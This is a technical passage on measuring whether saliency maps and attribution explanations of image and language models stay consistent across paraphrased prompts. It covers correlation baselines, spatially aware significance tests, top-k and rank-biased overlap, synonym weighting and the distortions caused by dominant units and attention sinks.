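The baseline for the size of the scores has the opposite problem. It randomly divides a fixed total importance of 0.4 among the features, twice, and takes the typical straight-line distance between the two results. For the ten features of the larger credit dataset, the published formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, but the average distance between a run with random rows and the full-data result was only 0.006 to 0.010. As these small distances suggest, the share of run pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% in the main results. Hwang and colleagues say that this does not establish stability, and they describe the baselines as yardsticks rather than significance tests. A floor measured on real maps avoids most of these choices.

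### Placing a result between the floor and the ceiling

Suppose the maps for two wordings have a mean correlation of 0.62. Reruns with punctuation changes give a ceiling of 0.95, and unrelated questions about the same pictures give a floor of 0.55. The rescaled score is the part of the available range that the paraphrases cover:

(observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.62 − 0.55) / (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.175

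A correlation of 0.62 is only slightly higher than the value for unrelated questions and far below the value for nearly identical prompts, even though it is moderate to strong by the textbook labels.

The formula resembles chance-corrected measures of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which takes the agreement between two people's judgments, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The rescaled score is convenient for saliency maps but is not an accepted standard. A score of 0.175 does not mean that 17.5% of the explanation survived the rewording. The score also depends heavily on the choice of floor. If shuffled maps set the floor at zero, the same 0.62 gives 0.62/0.95 = 0.65. Both results are correct, but 0.65 measures agreement beyond random positions, while 0.175 measures agreement beyond what any question about the picture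 would produce.

The score becomes unstable when the ceiling and floor are close, because the formula divides by the gap between them. The table shows how much an error of 0.02 in the observed correlation changes the score.

| Ceiling | Floor | Observed | Rescaled score | If observed is 0.02 lower | If observed is 0.02 higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
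| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |

In the second row, an error that would hardly matter elsewhere moves the score from below the floor to more than halfway up the range. A floor of 0.90 suggests that this explainer and coefficient can't separate paraphrases from unrelated questions on these pictures. Adding another decimal place won't fix this, but changing the units or the coefficient may help.

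The same problem arises if the tester rescales each item separately and then averages. Suppose one item has a ceiling of 0.95, a floor of 0.55 and an observed correlation of 0.75, for a rescaled score of 0.50. Another has a ceiling of 0.95, a floor of 0.94 and an observed correlation of 0.90, for a score of −4. The two scores average −1.75. Averaging the ceilings, floors and observed correlations first, then rescaling once, gives 0.39. Whichever method the tester uses, the report should include the three original values so that readers can see how wide the gap between ceiling and floor was.

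### Why pixels exaggerate significance

Researchers often report a p-value with a correlation, meaning the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the two maps were unrelated. The usual calculation starts from

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of independent scores. In a saliency map, neighbouring pixels are rarely independent. Many explainers compute a coarse map and enlarge it to the size of the picture. A 16 by 16 map enlarged to 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, but if each patch is simply copied into a block of pixels, there are at most 256 separate values. The correlation is the same either way. With r = 0.10, t is 22.5 if n is the number of pixels and 1.6 if n is the number of patches.

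Even 256 is probably too many, since adjacent patches often cover the same object and get similar scores. Researchers who compare brain maps have studied this problem in detail. According to NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a 2026 benchmark for brain-mapping software, maps with realistic smoothness have only about 10 effective degrees of freedom (the n − 2 in the formula), whether they divide the brain into 70 regions or 400. The last row of the table uses this figure, though it may be different for saliency maps.

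| Scores treated as independent | t for r = 0.10 | p-value | Smallest correlation with p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,176 pixels | 22.5 | far below 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 256 patches | 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 12 (10 degrees of freedom) | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The p-value thus depends on a choice unrelated to the model. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* makes the same point about brain maps, where the size of a correlation is meaningful but the ordinary p-value reflects a rather arbitrary number of observations.

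### Permutation tests that keep the spatial structure

A permutation test avoids the formula by rearranging one map many times, correlating each rearranged version with the other map, and counting how often the result is at least as high as the real correlation. Shuffling the patches individually still makes too many correlations look significant, because it destroys the smoothness that makes high correlations likely. In the NiSpace benchmark, 60% to 70% of unrelated smooth maps appeared significantly correlated with this kind of shuffling, when the rate should have been 5%.

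The rearranged maps have to be as smooth as the original. For a rectangular saliency map, the simplest way is to slide the whole map sideways and up or down, moving whatever leaves one edge to the opposite edge. A 16 by 16 map has 255 such shifts besides its original position. If 12 of them correlate with the other map at least as well as the original does, p = (12 + 1)/(255 + 1) ≈ 0.05. The eight-patch bus maps have only seven shifts, so their p-value can't be lower than 1/8, however similar the maps are. Sliding also splits objects such as the bus at the edges, which makes the maps slightly unrealistic.

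Another method cuts the map into blocks and shuffles them, which preserves the structure inside each block but not between blocks. *Multi-scale spatial testing recovers gene programs missed by existing detection methods* does this with a 6 by 6 grid on slices of brain tissue. A 16 by 16 saliency map could use sixteen blocks of 4 by 4 patches. The blocks need to be larger than the map's typical bright area, or shuffling will break up most of the smoothness.

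More elaborate methods generate new random maps with the same smoothness, but some work better than others. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, tested three of them on simulated pairs of unrelated brain maps, again with a target of 5% false positives. Rotating the map around a sphere, the equivalent of sliding it, gave false positive rates of 5.7% to 12.3%, depending on smoothness. Shuffling the values and then smoothing them again gave rates of up to 36.3%. Their own method, which splits a map into coarse and fine patterns and rotates each set separately, stayed between 2.1% and 5.6%. However, a proper correction also makes real correlations harder to detect. Even this method missed many of them when the maps were very smooth, so a non-significant result on a very smooth map is weak evidence that two explanations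 differ.

The two approaches can give very different results. *Spatial nulls for significance testing*, a guide to another brain-mapping package, neuromaps, compares two brain maps that have 20,484 points and a correlation of 0.339. The formula for independent points would give a t of about 52, but the rotation test gives p = 0.178. When the points are averaged into 148 regions, the correlation rises to 0.416, but the p-value also rises, to 0.376. Both p-values come from 100 rotations, so neither could have been below 1/101.

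All of these methods move a map's bright areas away from their usual places, and in photographs the main object is usually near the middle. Two maps could therefore pass the test just because both are bright near the middle. With many pictures, the tester can keep every map whole and shuffle the pairing, comparing the first wording's map for one picture with the second wording's map for another. If the mean correlation of the true pairs is higher than almost all the means from shuffled pairings, the maps agree more than smoothness and a general tendency to be bright near the middle would explain. This requires the same grid for every picture.

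### Confidence intervals from whole items

For a test with many items, an interval around the mean correlation is usually more informative than a p-value for each pair of maps. The tester can compute the interval with the bootstrap from the previous section, which draws whole items at random with replacement. For each draw, the tester recomputes the observed mean, the ceiling, the floor and the rescaled score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

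Sampling individual pairs rather than whole items would make the interval too narrow, because pairs from the same item share maps. Suppose there are 100 items with 10 pairs each, the item means have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the pairs within an item have nearly equal values. Sampling whole items gives an interval of about ±0.04, while treating the 1,000 pairs as independent gives ±0.012, about three times too narrow. If several questions concern the same photograph, the tester should sample whole photographs, because questions about one photograph are likely to be easy or hard together.

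In the example with an observed correlation of 0.62 and a floor of 0.55, the difference is 0.07. If this difference varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval for 100 items runs from about 0.02 to 0.12. Dividing by the gap of 0.40 between ceiling and floor, and ignoring the uncertainty in that gap, gives a rescaled score between about 0.05 and 0.30. The explanations correlate more across paraphrases than across unrelated questions, but even the top of the interval is less than a third of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

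A small p-value is evidence that two sets of maps are related, but it doesn't show how similar they are. With enough items, even a mean correlation of 0.10 will be highly significant. In this example, the correlation of 0.62 would almost certainly differ significantly from zero, but so would the 0.55 between maps for unrelated questions.

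## Low correlation between explanations that agree

Two saliency maps can highlight the same evidence and still have a correlation near zero. The unimportant units may have changed order at random, the highest scores may have moved by a patch or two, or the prompts may use different words for the same thing. Less strict measures help in each case, but they can also hide real differences.

### Noise among unimportant units

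In an example from Neely and colleagues, six explainers scored the words of a sentence from a film review, which a transformer had to classify as positive or negative. The maps of their scores look broadly alike, and nearly all highlight the word "technically", but the mean Kendall's tau between explainers was 0.01. In another example, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the explainers highlighted different words, yet the mean was slightly higher, at 0.05.

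This can happen because Kendall's tau counts every pair of units equally. Suppose that m important units out of n keep the same top places in both maps, while the other units are in random order. The expected value is then

E[τ] = 1 − (n − m)(n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The correlation is 0.64 when three of 8 units are important, but only 0.04 when three of 146 are, even though the maps agree perfectly on the important units.

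These sizes are realistic. The yes/no prompts that Chlenski and colleagues studied averaged about 8 sentences, or 146 words. Removing a piece of the prompt changed the model's internal state, but mostly in directions that had almost no effect on the choice between the two answers. Most units therefore had scores near zero, so tiny differences could decide their order.

A Pearson correlation far above the Spearman correlation is a sign of this problem. In the invented eight-patch maps, the Pearson correlation is 0.97 and the Spearman correlation is 0.17. The tester can also leave out the units that score near zero in both maps and recompute the rank correlation. If it rises sharply, those units were causing the low value.

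Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations. Their argument is about comparing different explainers on the same input, where several rankings may be equally faithful and no explainer can serve as the standard. A paraphrase test uses the same explainer for every wording, so there is more reason to expect similar rankings.

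Noise among unimportant words probably doesn't explain most of Neely and colleagues' results either. On the transformer, the mean Kendall's tau was at most 0.29 for every pair of explainers, except when one was built on the other. They also computed Pearson correlations and got similar results. Those correlations should have been much higher if the explainers had usually agreed about the few words with large scores. The "technically" example shows that a low rank correlation can mislead, but many of the other maps probably did highlight different words.

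### Top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap

The simplest remedy is to ignore the low-scoring units. Let Sₖ be the k highest-scored units in one map and Tₖ the k highest in the other. Two common measures are

top-k overlap = |Sₖ ∩ Tₖ| / k

Jaccard index = |Sₖ ∩ Tₖ| / |Sₖ ∪ Tₖ|

The Jaccard index divides the number of shared units by the number of distinct units across both sets, so it is lower than the top-k overlap unless the sets are identical or share nothing. If two maps share two of their top three units, the top-k overlap is 0.67 and the Jaccard index is 0.50. Unrelated maps with n units have an average top-k overlap of k/n, or 0.63 for the top five of eight patches.

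In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues prefer top-k measures to the straight-line distance between two maps. In their example with six features, such as savings and income, one altered map is at a straight-line distance of 0.58 from the original and shares two of its top three features, while another is at 0.60 and shares all three. In their image example, the closer map shares 36% of the original's top 50 features and the more distant one shares 92%.

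Rank-biased overlap avoids choosing a single k. It averages the top-d overlap, A_d, over every depth d from 1 to n, and gives more weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d + pⁿ Aₙ

The number p is between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the first few places. In a long list, the top three places have about 95% of the weight when p is 0.5, 84% when it is 0.7 and 52% when it is 0.9. The last term ensures that identical lists score 1. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) prints the formula without this term, which would give two identical lists of seven words a score of 0.52 at p = 0.9. The standard scores in the paper's first example match the full formula, but any software is still worth testing on two identical maps, which should score 1.

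Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, chose rank-biased overlap for text because it can compare lists with different words or lengths. Paraphrases require this because replacing a word removes it from one of the lists. The weights depend only on rank, so a narrow lead for the top word counts the same as a large one.

Both remedies depend on a number that the tester has to choose, and this choice can decide the result. For the two maps of the red bus, in which the four bus patches rank highest both times but in a different order, the measures give:

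| Measure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 |
| Top-4 overlap | 1.00 |
| Top-5 overlap | 0.80 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 0.62 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.84 |

Someone could make the explanation look stable by reporting the top-2 overlap, or unstable by reporting the top-1 overlap.

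The same problem affects published findings. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) tests LIME with an algorithm that replaces words in a text with close synonyms while keeping the classifier's prediction the same. The algorithm succeeds if the new explanation's similarity to the original falls below a threshold. In one example, the similarity between the same two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

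On descriptions of medical symptoms, with a threshold of 50%, the algorithm succeeded 98% of the time when the measure was the Jaccard index. The success rate was 24% for rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5, 8% with p = 0.9, and 2% for a version of the Jaccard index that gives more weight to words with higher LIME scores. The algorithm also used each measure to choose its replacements, so these differences come partly from the search. But a reader could conclude from the first figure that LIME is very unstable and from the last that it is very robust.

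There is no general rule for k. Neely and colleagues note that it is hard to choose k systematically across models, tasks and datasets, and they cite work that found widespread disagreement between explainers whether k was fixed or variable. It is probably best to match k to what users see, so that k is 3 if the interface highlights three words. The same reasoning applies to p. In their 2023 study, Burger and colleagues chose p so that the top two words had 95% of the weight in tweets averaging 11 words, and the top five had 90% in film reviews averaging 230 words.

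The tester should fix k or p before seeing the results and show how the conclusion changes with other values. These measures also need a ceiling and a floor. When Burger and colleagues changed only the number of samples that LIME used, its explanations of a film review were on average 71.5% similar to the original explanation. A similar value after rewording would not be evidence that the rewording had any effect.

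### Small shifts in place

Image maps can also differ because a bright area has moved slightly. Top-k overlap, like the correlation coefficients, ignores how far the area moved. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this makes explanations look more fragile than they are. They report that random noise can look as damaging under these measures as a change designed to alter the map.

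The table shows their averages for integrated gradients after random noise is added. The overlap covers the top 1,000 pixels of the flower photographs and the top 100 of the other images.

| Images | Noise per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Top-k overlap | Spearman | Kendall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Clothing | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
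| Traffic signs | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Flowers | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

These figures support a weaker claim than the one in the paper. Designed changes reduced the overlap more than random noise did for both digits and clothing, to about 0.40. For three of the flower photographs, designed changes left an overlap of 0.04 to 0.45, compared with an average of 0.82 after random noise. The noise on the digits was also about ten times as strong as the noise on the flowers, which may partly explain the low rank correlations for digits. Still, random noise changed almost half of the top pixels on the clothing images.

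The remedy that Kamath and colleagues propose is to count near misses. Let N_w(S) be the set of all pixels within w rows and w columns of a pixel in S. Their locality-sensitive measures are

precision = |Sₖ ∩ N_w(Tₖ)| / k

recall = |Tₖ ∩ N_w(Sₖ)| / k

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. The two can differ a good deal. For one flower photograph, precision was 0.62 and recall was 0.40 with a tolerance of two pixels, compared with an ordinary top-1,000 overlap of 0.14. To compute rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues first replace each pixel's score with the average score in the square around it, then correlate the smoothed maps.

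The bus maps are a simple case of a one-patch shift. The highest score is in patch 2 for the first wording, and in patch 3, immediately to its right, for the second. The top-1 overlap is 0, but with a tolerance of one patch it is 1. The tolerance seems fair here because both patches show the upper part of the bus.

But the same tolerance would also hide a real change. The picture has only two rows of four patches, so six of the eight, including the building and the pavement, are within one patch of patch 2. If the reworded question had moved the highest score from the bus to the building, the result would still be 1. On a grid of 24 by 24 patches, the same tolerance covers at most 9 of 576, so an accidental match is much less likely. Even on that grid, a small object can be one patch away from another that would imply a different explanation.

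Kamath and colleagues prove that a wider tolerance can never lower the score, so a tester could raise almost any result by increasing w. The effect is especially strong when k is large. On ImageNet photographs, random noise reduced the top-1,000 overlap for integrated gradients to 0.26. With a tolerance of three pixels, recall was 0.71, and it rose to 0.84 when the researchers chose the top pixels so that none was within three rows and columns of another.

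Spreading out the pixels this way makes the squares around them cover more of the picture. Each square has 49 pixels, and each picture has about 51,500, so a thousand squares could cover anywhere from roughly a third of the picture to 95% of it. A map with its highest scores in random places would therefore have a recall between about 0.3 and 0.95. The 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing this floor, so the tester should measure it with the same tolerance.

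Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people and reported that 70% of the responses agreed with the locality-sensitive measure and 30% with ordinary top-k overlap. But they counted a response as agreeing with top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map to the altered one, and counted all other responses as agreeing with their own measure, including those from people who found the two maps dissimilar but related to the picture. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the new measure matches human judgment.

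If someone has marked the objects in the picture, comparing each object's share of the total score is better. In both bus maps, the four bus patches have 82% of the total. This figure stays the same when score moves between bus patches but falls when score moves from the bus to the building, even if the building is only one patch away.

Another spatial measure is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which the image test suite by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar reports alongside Spearman correlation and the Jaccard index. It compares two maps, x and y, in one small window at a time and then averages the results:

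SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the mean scores in the window, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, σₓᵧ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The formula gives 1 if the two windows are identical. A window scores well when both maps have similar average brightness, contrast and pattern.

SSIM is a poor remedy for a shift in a narrow bright spot, because it still compares patches in the same positions within each window. Suppose a 4 by 4 window has one patch with a score of 1 and fifteen with a score of 0. If the bright patch moves one place within the window, the brightness and contrast stay the same, but the window's SSIM is about −0.06. A shift lowers SSIM less when the bright areas are broad and smooth. SSIM is also 1 in every window where both maps are blank, so two maps with large empty areas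 in common can have a high average SSIM even if their bright spots are in different places.

### Synonyms counted as different words

When the units are words, a paraphrase can lower the similarity score just by replacing words, unless the tester aligns them first. If the score rises sharply after alignment, synonyms probably caused the low score.

Burger gives an example in which a patient describes a rash. The reworded text changes "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". LIME ranks the words as follows.

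| Rank | Original text | Reworded text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The lists share four of ten distinct words, so the Jaccard index is 0.40. Burger's synonym-weighted version adds partial credit for each replaced word:

J_w = Σ Syn(a, M(a)) / |A ∪ B|

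A and B are the two lists, and M(a) is the word in B that corresponds to word a in A. Syn is 1 for identical words and lower for less similar ones. In the main experiments, Syn is the cosine similarity of word embeddings trained on tweets.

The weighted score in the example is 0.64, so the three replaced words must have added about 2.4 to the numerator, on top of 4 from the shared words. Even perfect synonyms would give only 7/10, or 0.70, because the denominator still counts "worried" and "alarmed" as two words. Burger also describes a version that counts each pair once, which would divide by seven instead of ten and raise the score to 0.91, so a report has to state which version it used.

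Burger applied synonym weights to the explanations that the word-replacement algorithm had successfully altered. The average Jaccard index rose from 0.42 to 0.59 for tweets and from 0.43 to 0.54 for symptom descriptions. The table gives more detail for the symptom descriptions, with a success threshold of 50%. The footrule adds up how many places each word has moved, and the study converts the total into a similarity.

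| Measure | Mean similarity, standard | Mean similarity, weighted | Attacks that succeed, standard | Attacks that succeed, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard index | 0.47 | 0.57 | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.46 | 0.70 | 92% | 0% |
| "Kendall's tau" | 0.36 | 0.37 | 100% | 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 20% | 12% |
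| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 8% | 0% |

The fall from 98% to 8% makes the effect look larger than it is. The algorithm stops once the similarity drops below the threshold, so most results are only slightly below it, and a small increase in similarity can turn a success into a failure. Burger also added the weights only after the algorithm had finished. An algorithm designed to lower the weighted score from the start would probably succeed more often.

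Rank-biased overlap hardly changes when p is 0.5 or 0.7, but it rises by 0.04 to 0.12 when p is 0.9. Burger attributes the small changes to the measure's weighting. This makes sense if most of the replaced words are low in the list, where a low p gives almost no weight. For such tests, a low p already avoids much of the synonym problem, but it also ignores most of the list.

Both the 2024 and 2025 studies conclude that Kendall's tau is too sensitive for this kind of test, because the algorithm succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases at every threshold. But the formula in both papers counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, whereas the usual Kendall's tau counts the pairs of words that change order. If the last of seven words moves to the top and the others each move down one place, every position has a different word, so the papers' formula gives a similarity of 0. The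 usual Kendall's tau would be 0.43. The studies' conclusion is reasonable for the position count, but it is little evidence about the coefficient that most researchers use.

Synonym weights can also hide real changes in meaning. Embeddings give similar values to words that appear in similar contexts, which can include opposites such as "good" and "bad". In another of Burger's examples, the reworded text replaces "heartburn" with "indigestion". Many people use the two words interchangeably, but a doctor may not, since indigestion covers a wider range of complaints. The weights raise the Jaccard index from 0.50 to 0.62, even though "heartburn" was the most important word in the original explanation and "indigestion" was only fifth in the new one. Rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 rises only from 0.16 to 0.17, which seems more accurate.

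The weighted footrule is even more forgiving. It divides the number of places a word has moved by the similarity between the old word and the new one. If the replacement has the same rank as the original, the distance is zero even if it is a weak synonym. This may partly explain why every attack in the table failed under this measure.

One of the weighted scores for the rash example also looks wrong. Rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 gives half its weight to the first place, where one list has "rash" and the other has "body". The score should therefore be at most 0.50, but the paper gives 0.88. Either the calculation treated "rash" and "body" as close synonyms, or it contains an error.

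A stricter option is to give credit only to pairs of words that a thesaurus lists as synonyms. When Burger did this for tweets, the average Jaccard index rose to 0.51 and 34% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 0.59 and 1% when the weights came from embeddings. The source of the synonym scores therefore matters for the Jaccard index, although Burger concludes that it is not particularly important. In a small test, a person can approve the word pairs while checking the paraphrases, and the report can list every pair that received credit.

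### Choosing a measure

| Symptom | Measure to add | What to report with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson is high but Spearman or Kendall is low | Top-k overlap or rank-biased overlap | Results for several values of k or p |
| The highest scores are in neighbouring patches | Top-k overlap with a tolerance, or the share of the score on each object | The floor with the same tolerance |
| The important words differ but mean the same | Synonym-weighted Jaccard index | The word pairs that received credit |

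## High correlation between explanations that say little

Suppose a prompt consists of a question and four documents, and an explainer scores each of the five segments. The table shows invented scores for two wordings of the question.

| Segment | Map A | Map B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Document 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Document 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 0.05 |

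The Pearson correlation between the maps is 0.996. If we leave out the question and compare only the documents, the correlation is −0.86, because map B ranks them in the opposite order. Someone looking for the most important document would choose document 1 from map A and document 4 from map B.

### One unit that dominates every map

The high correlation comes mostly from the question. Its score is 0.72 above the mean of 0.20 in both maps, so it contributes 80% of the sum in the numerator of Pearson's formula. The documents contribute the rest regardless of their order, because all their scores are well below the mean.

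No other arrangement of the documents' scores could have lowered the correlation much. Suppose both maps have n non-negative scores that add up to 1, and the same unit has a share s in each. If s² is greater than 1/n, the lowest possible Pearson correlation is

r_min = (s² − 1/n) / (s² + (1 − s)² − 1/n)

The correlation is lowest when each map gives all its remaining score to a single unit, and that unit differs between the two maps. For five segments, the minimum correlation is 0.99 when the dominant unit has a share of 0.92. It falls to 0.92 for a share of 0.8 and to 0.17 for a share of 0.5, so the problem is serious only when one unit is very dominant.

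The Spearman correlation between maps A and B is 0, so a large gap between the two coefficients is a warning sign here too. But a rank correlation can be too high when there are few units. If the same unit always ranks first and the others are in random order, the average Spearman correlation is 3/(n + 1), which is 0.50 for five segments and 0.27 for ten.

A simple check is to compute the correlation with and without the dominant unit and report that unit's share of the total score. The dominant unit may still be the main finding, for example if one sentence of a contract actually determines the model's answer.

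### When the question itself dominates

Occlusion can easily produce maps like A and B, because a language model is unlikely to give the same answer once the question is removed. Sengupta and colleagues noticed this while testing their explainer, RISE. It scores each segment by how much information the segment adds about the output beyond the rest of the prompt, so an exact copy of another segment should score zero.

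They tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 20 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of the prompts, and compared maps only when the output stayed the same. The duplication score measures how much an explainer spreads credit across repeated text.

| Explainer | Spearman correlation | Top-5 overlap | Duplication score (lower is better) |
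| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Occlusion had the most stable ranking. But in an example prompt from Sengupta and colleagues, it gave 0.92 to the question, 0.08 to one of the three passages and nothing to the other segments. They argue that this kind of stability is misleading, because removing the question disrupts the output whatever evidence the passages contain.

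The 0.92 is reasonable, since the question clearly affects the answer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which passage the model used. The RISE map for the same prompt is harder to defend because it gives the question a score of about zero. That score should mean that the rest of the prompt already contains the question's information, but most passages could support many different questions.

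The numbers are also a poor basis for ranking the three explainers. According to the text, RISE handles duplication better than the alternatives, but attention has the lowest duplication score in the table. In an appendix, RISE has Spearman correlations of 0.69 to 0.74 for the three kinds of change, which can't average to 0.31. In a separate test on 30 prompts, occlusion and RISE have identical means and standard deviations on both measures, which is very unlikely for two different methods. The 0.92 comes from a single prompt, so we don't know how often the question dominated.

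Correlating only the passages' scores and reporting the question's share separately, as for any prompt with a shared document, avoids this problem.

### Patches that attract attention whatever the question

Images can also have dominant units. As described earlier, Kang and colleagues found background patches in one model that received high attention regardless of the word examined. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for such patches in ten vision-language models from four families. They used pictures with a box around the object in question, and counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention.

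In seven of the ten models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image, measured at the layer where they were strongest. In the other three, they received at most 12%. Pixtral-12B had about one sink per picture, which received 76% of the attention.

If the same patch has 76% of the score in both maps, the formula above gives a Pearson correlation of at least 0.91 for a picture with thousands of patches. In practice it would probably be higher. For example, if one wording spreads the remaining 24% evenly over 100 patches on a bus and the other spreads it evenly over 100 patches on a building, the correlation is 0.999. The effect would usually be weaker in a map that averages many layers.

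Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models needed the sinks. For each token, a transformer computes a key, a list of numbers that helps determine how much attention the token attracts. The sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the text token that attracted the most attention. When the researchers reduced the component of the sinks' keys in this direction to a typical value for the image, the attention went back to that text token.

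For the four models with strong sinks whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, the edited version gave the same answer as the original 94% to 99% of the time. Before the edit, the patch with the most attention was almost never on the object in question. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of pictures, depending on the model. The sinks therefore dominated the maps but contributed very little to the answers.

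The three Gemma-4 models were an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so the question's tokens can't attend to the text token that would normally absorb spare attention, and a few image patches absorb it instead. The models do read information from those patches, and the same edit changed 4% to 22% of the answers. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a dominant patch is irrelevant.

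A simpler remedy is to divide out what the maps have in common. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) divides each patch's attention by the attention it receives when the prompt is "Write a general description of the image." A patch that gets equally high attention under both prompts scores only 1, while one that gets more attention under the question scores higher. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) does the same for eight medical models before comparing their attention with the relevant regions. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which studies aerial and satellite images, also contrasts each question with a query about the whole scene, because attention often falls on eye-catching areas that have little to do with the question.

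For a paraphrase test, the tester can divide the maps for both wordings by the same generic map and then correlate the results. But this can create a new kind of false agreement, because if a patch's generic score happens to be 0.0005 instead of a typical 0.001, its relative score doubles in both maps. The maps for unrelated questions that set the floor also need to be divided by the generic map, so that the floor includes this effect.

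### Correlation ignores the size of the scores

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question about a four-sentence document, and the margin between "yes" and "no" is 3.0 for both wordings of the question. Occlusion removes each sentence in turn and records how far the margin falls.

| Sentence removed | Fall in margin, first wording | Fall in margin, second wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
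| 2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Every score in the second map is a tenth of the corresponding score in the first, so the Pearson, cosine, Spearman and Kendall coefficients are all 1, as is top-k overlap for every k. But the model hardly relies on the document with the second wording. Removing sentence 1 only lowers the margin to 2.6, whereas with the first wording it changes the answer to "no".

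Medical researchers make the same mistake when they compare measuring instruments. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* discusses two meters for measuring how fast a person can breathe out. Their readings had a correlation of 0.94, which shows that the readings were related but not that they agreed.

The easiest remedy is to report each map's total, which is 5.6 for the first wording and 0.56 for the second. Another is to report a distance such as

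D = Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ| / (Σ|xᵢ| + Σ|yᵢ|)

This is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that give positive scores to entirely different units. In the example it is 5.04/6.16 = 0.82.

Testers who prefer a coefficient can use the concordance coefficient, which *Omics data in relative values are almost subcompositionally coherent* uses to compare biological measurements:

C = 2r sₓsᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

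Here r is the Pearson correlation, sₓ and sᵧ are the standard deviations, and x̄ and ȳ are the means. C reaches 1 only if the two lists are identical. In the example it is 0.12.

These measures help only if the tester computes them before rescaling the maps to add up to 1. Some comparisons of saliency maps include this rescaling. The histogram similarity in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), for instance, normalises both maps and then adds up the smaller of the two scores for each unit, which gives the maps in the example a perfect 1.

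But measures of size don't solve the problem of a dominant unit. Maps A and B have the same total, a distance D of only 0.06 and a histogram similarity of 0.94. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite for these maps because each gives a score of zero to a document that has a positive score in the other. Adding a small constant to every score makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends heavily on the constant.

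Explanations can differ in size even when the model relied on the input to the same degree. When only two answers are possible, the gradient of an answer's probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin. If p is 0.60 for one wording and 0.99 for the other, the gradient map of the probability will be about 24 times as large for the first, even if the margin responds identically to the input. It is therefore better to compare totals on the margin.

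For attention, the useful total is the image's share of the attention over the whole prompt. Rescaling the image's scores to add up to 1 removes this information, so a model that puts 2% of its attention on the image can have the same map as one that puts 40% there.

### What happens when consistency is a training goal

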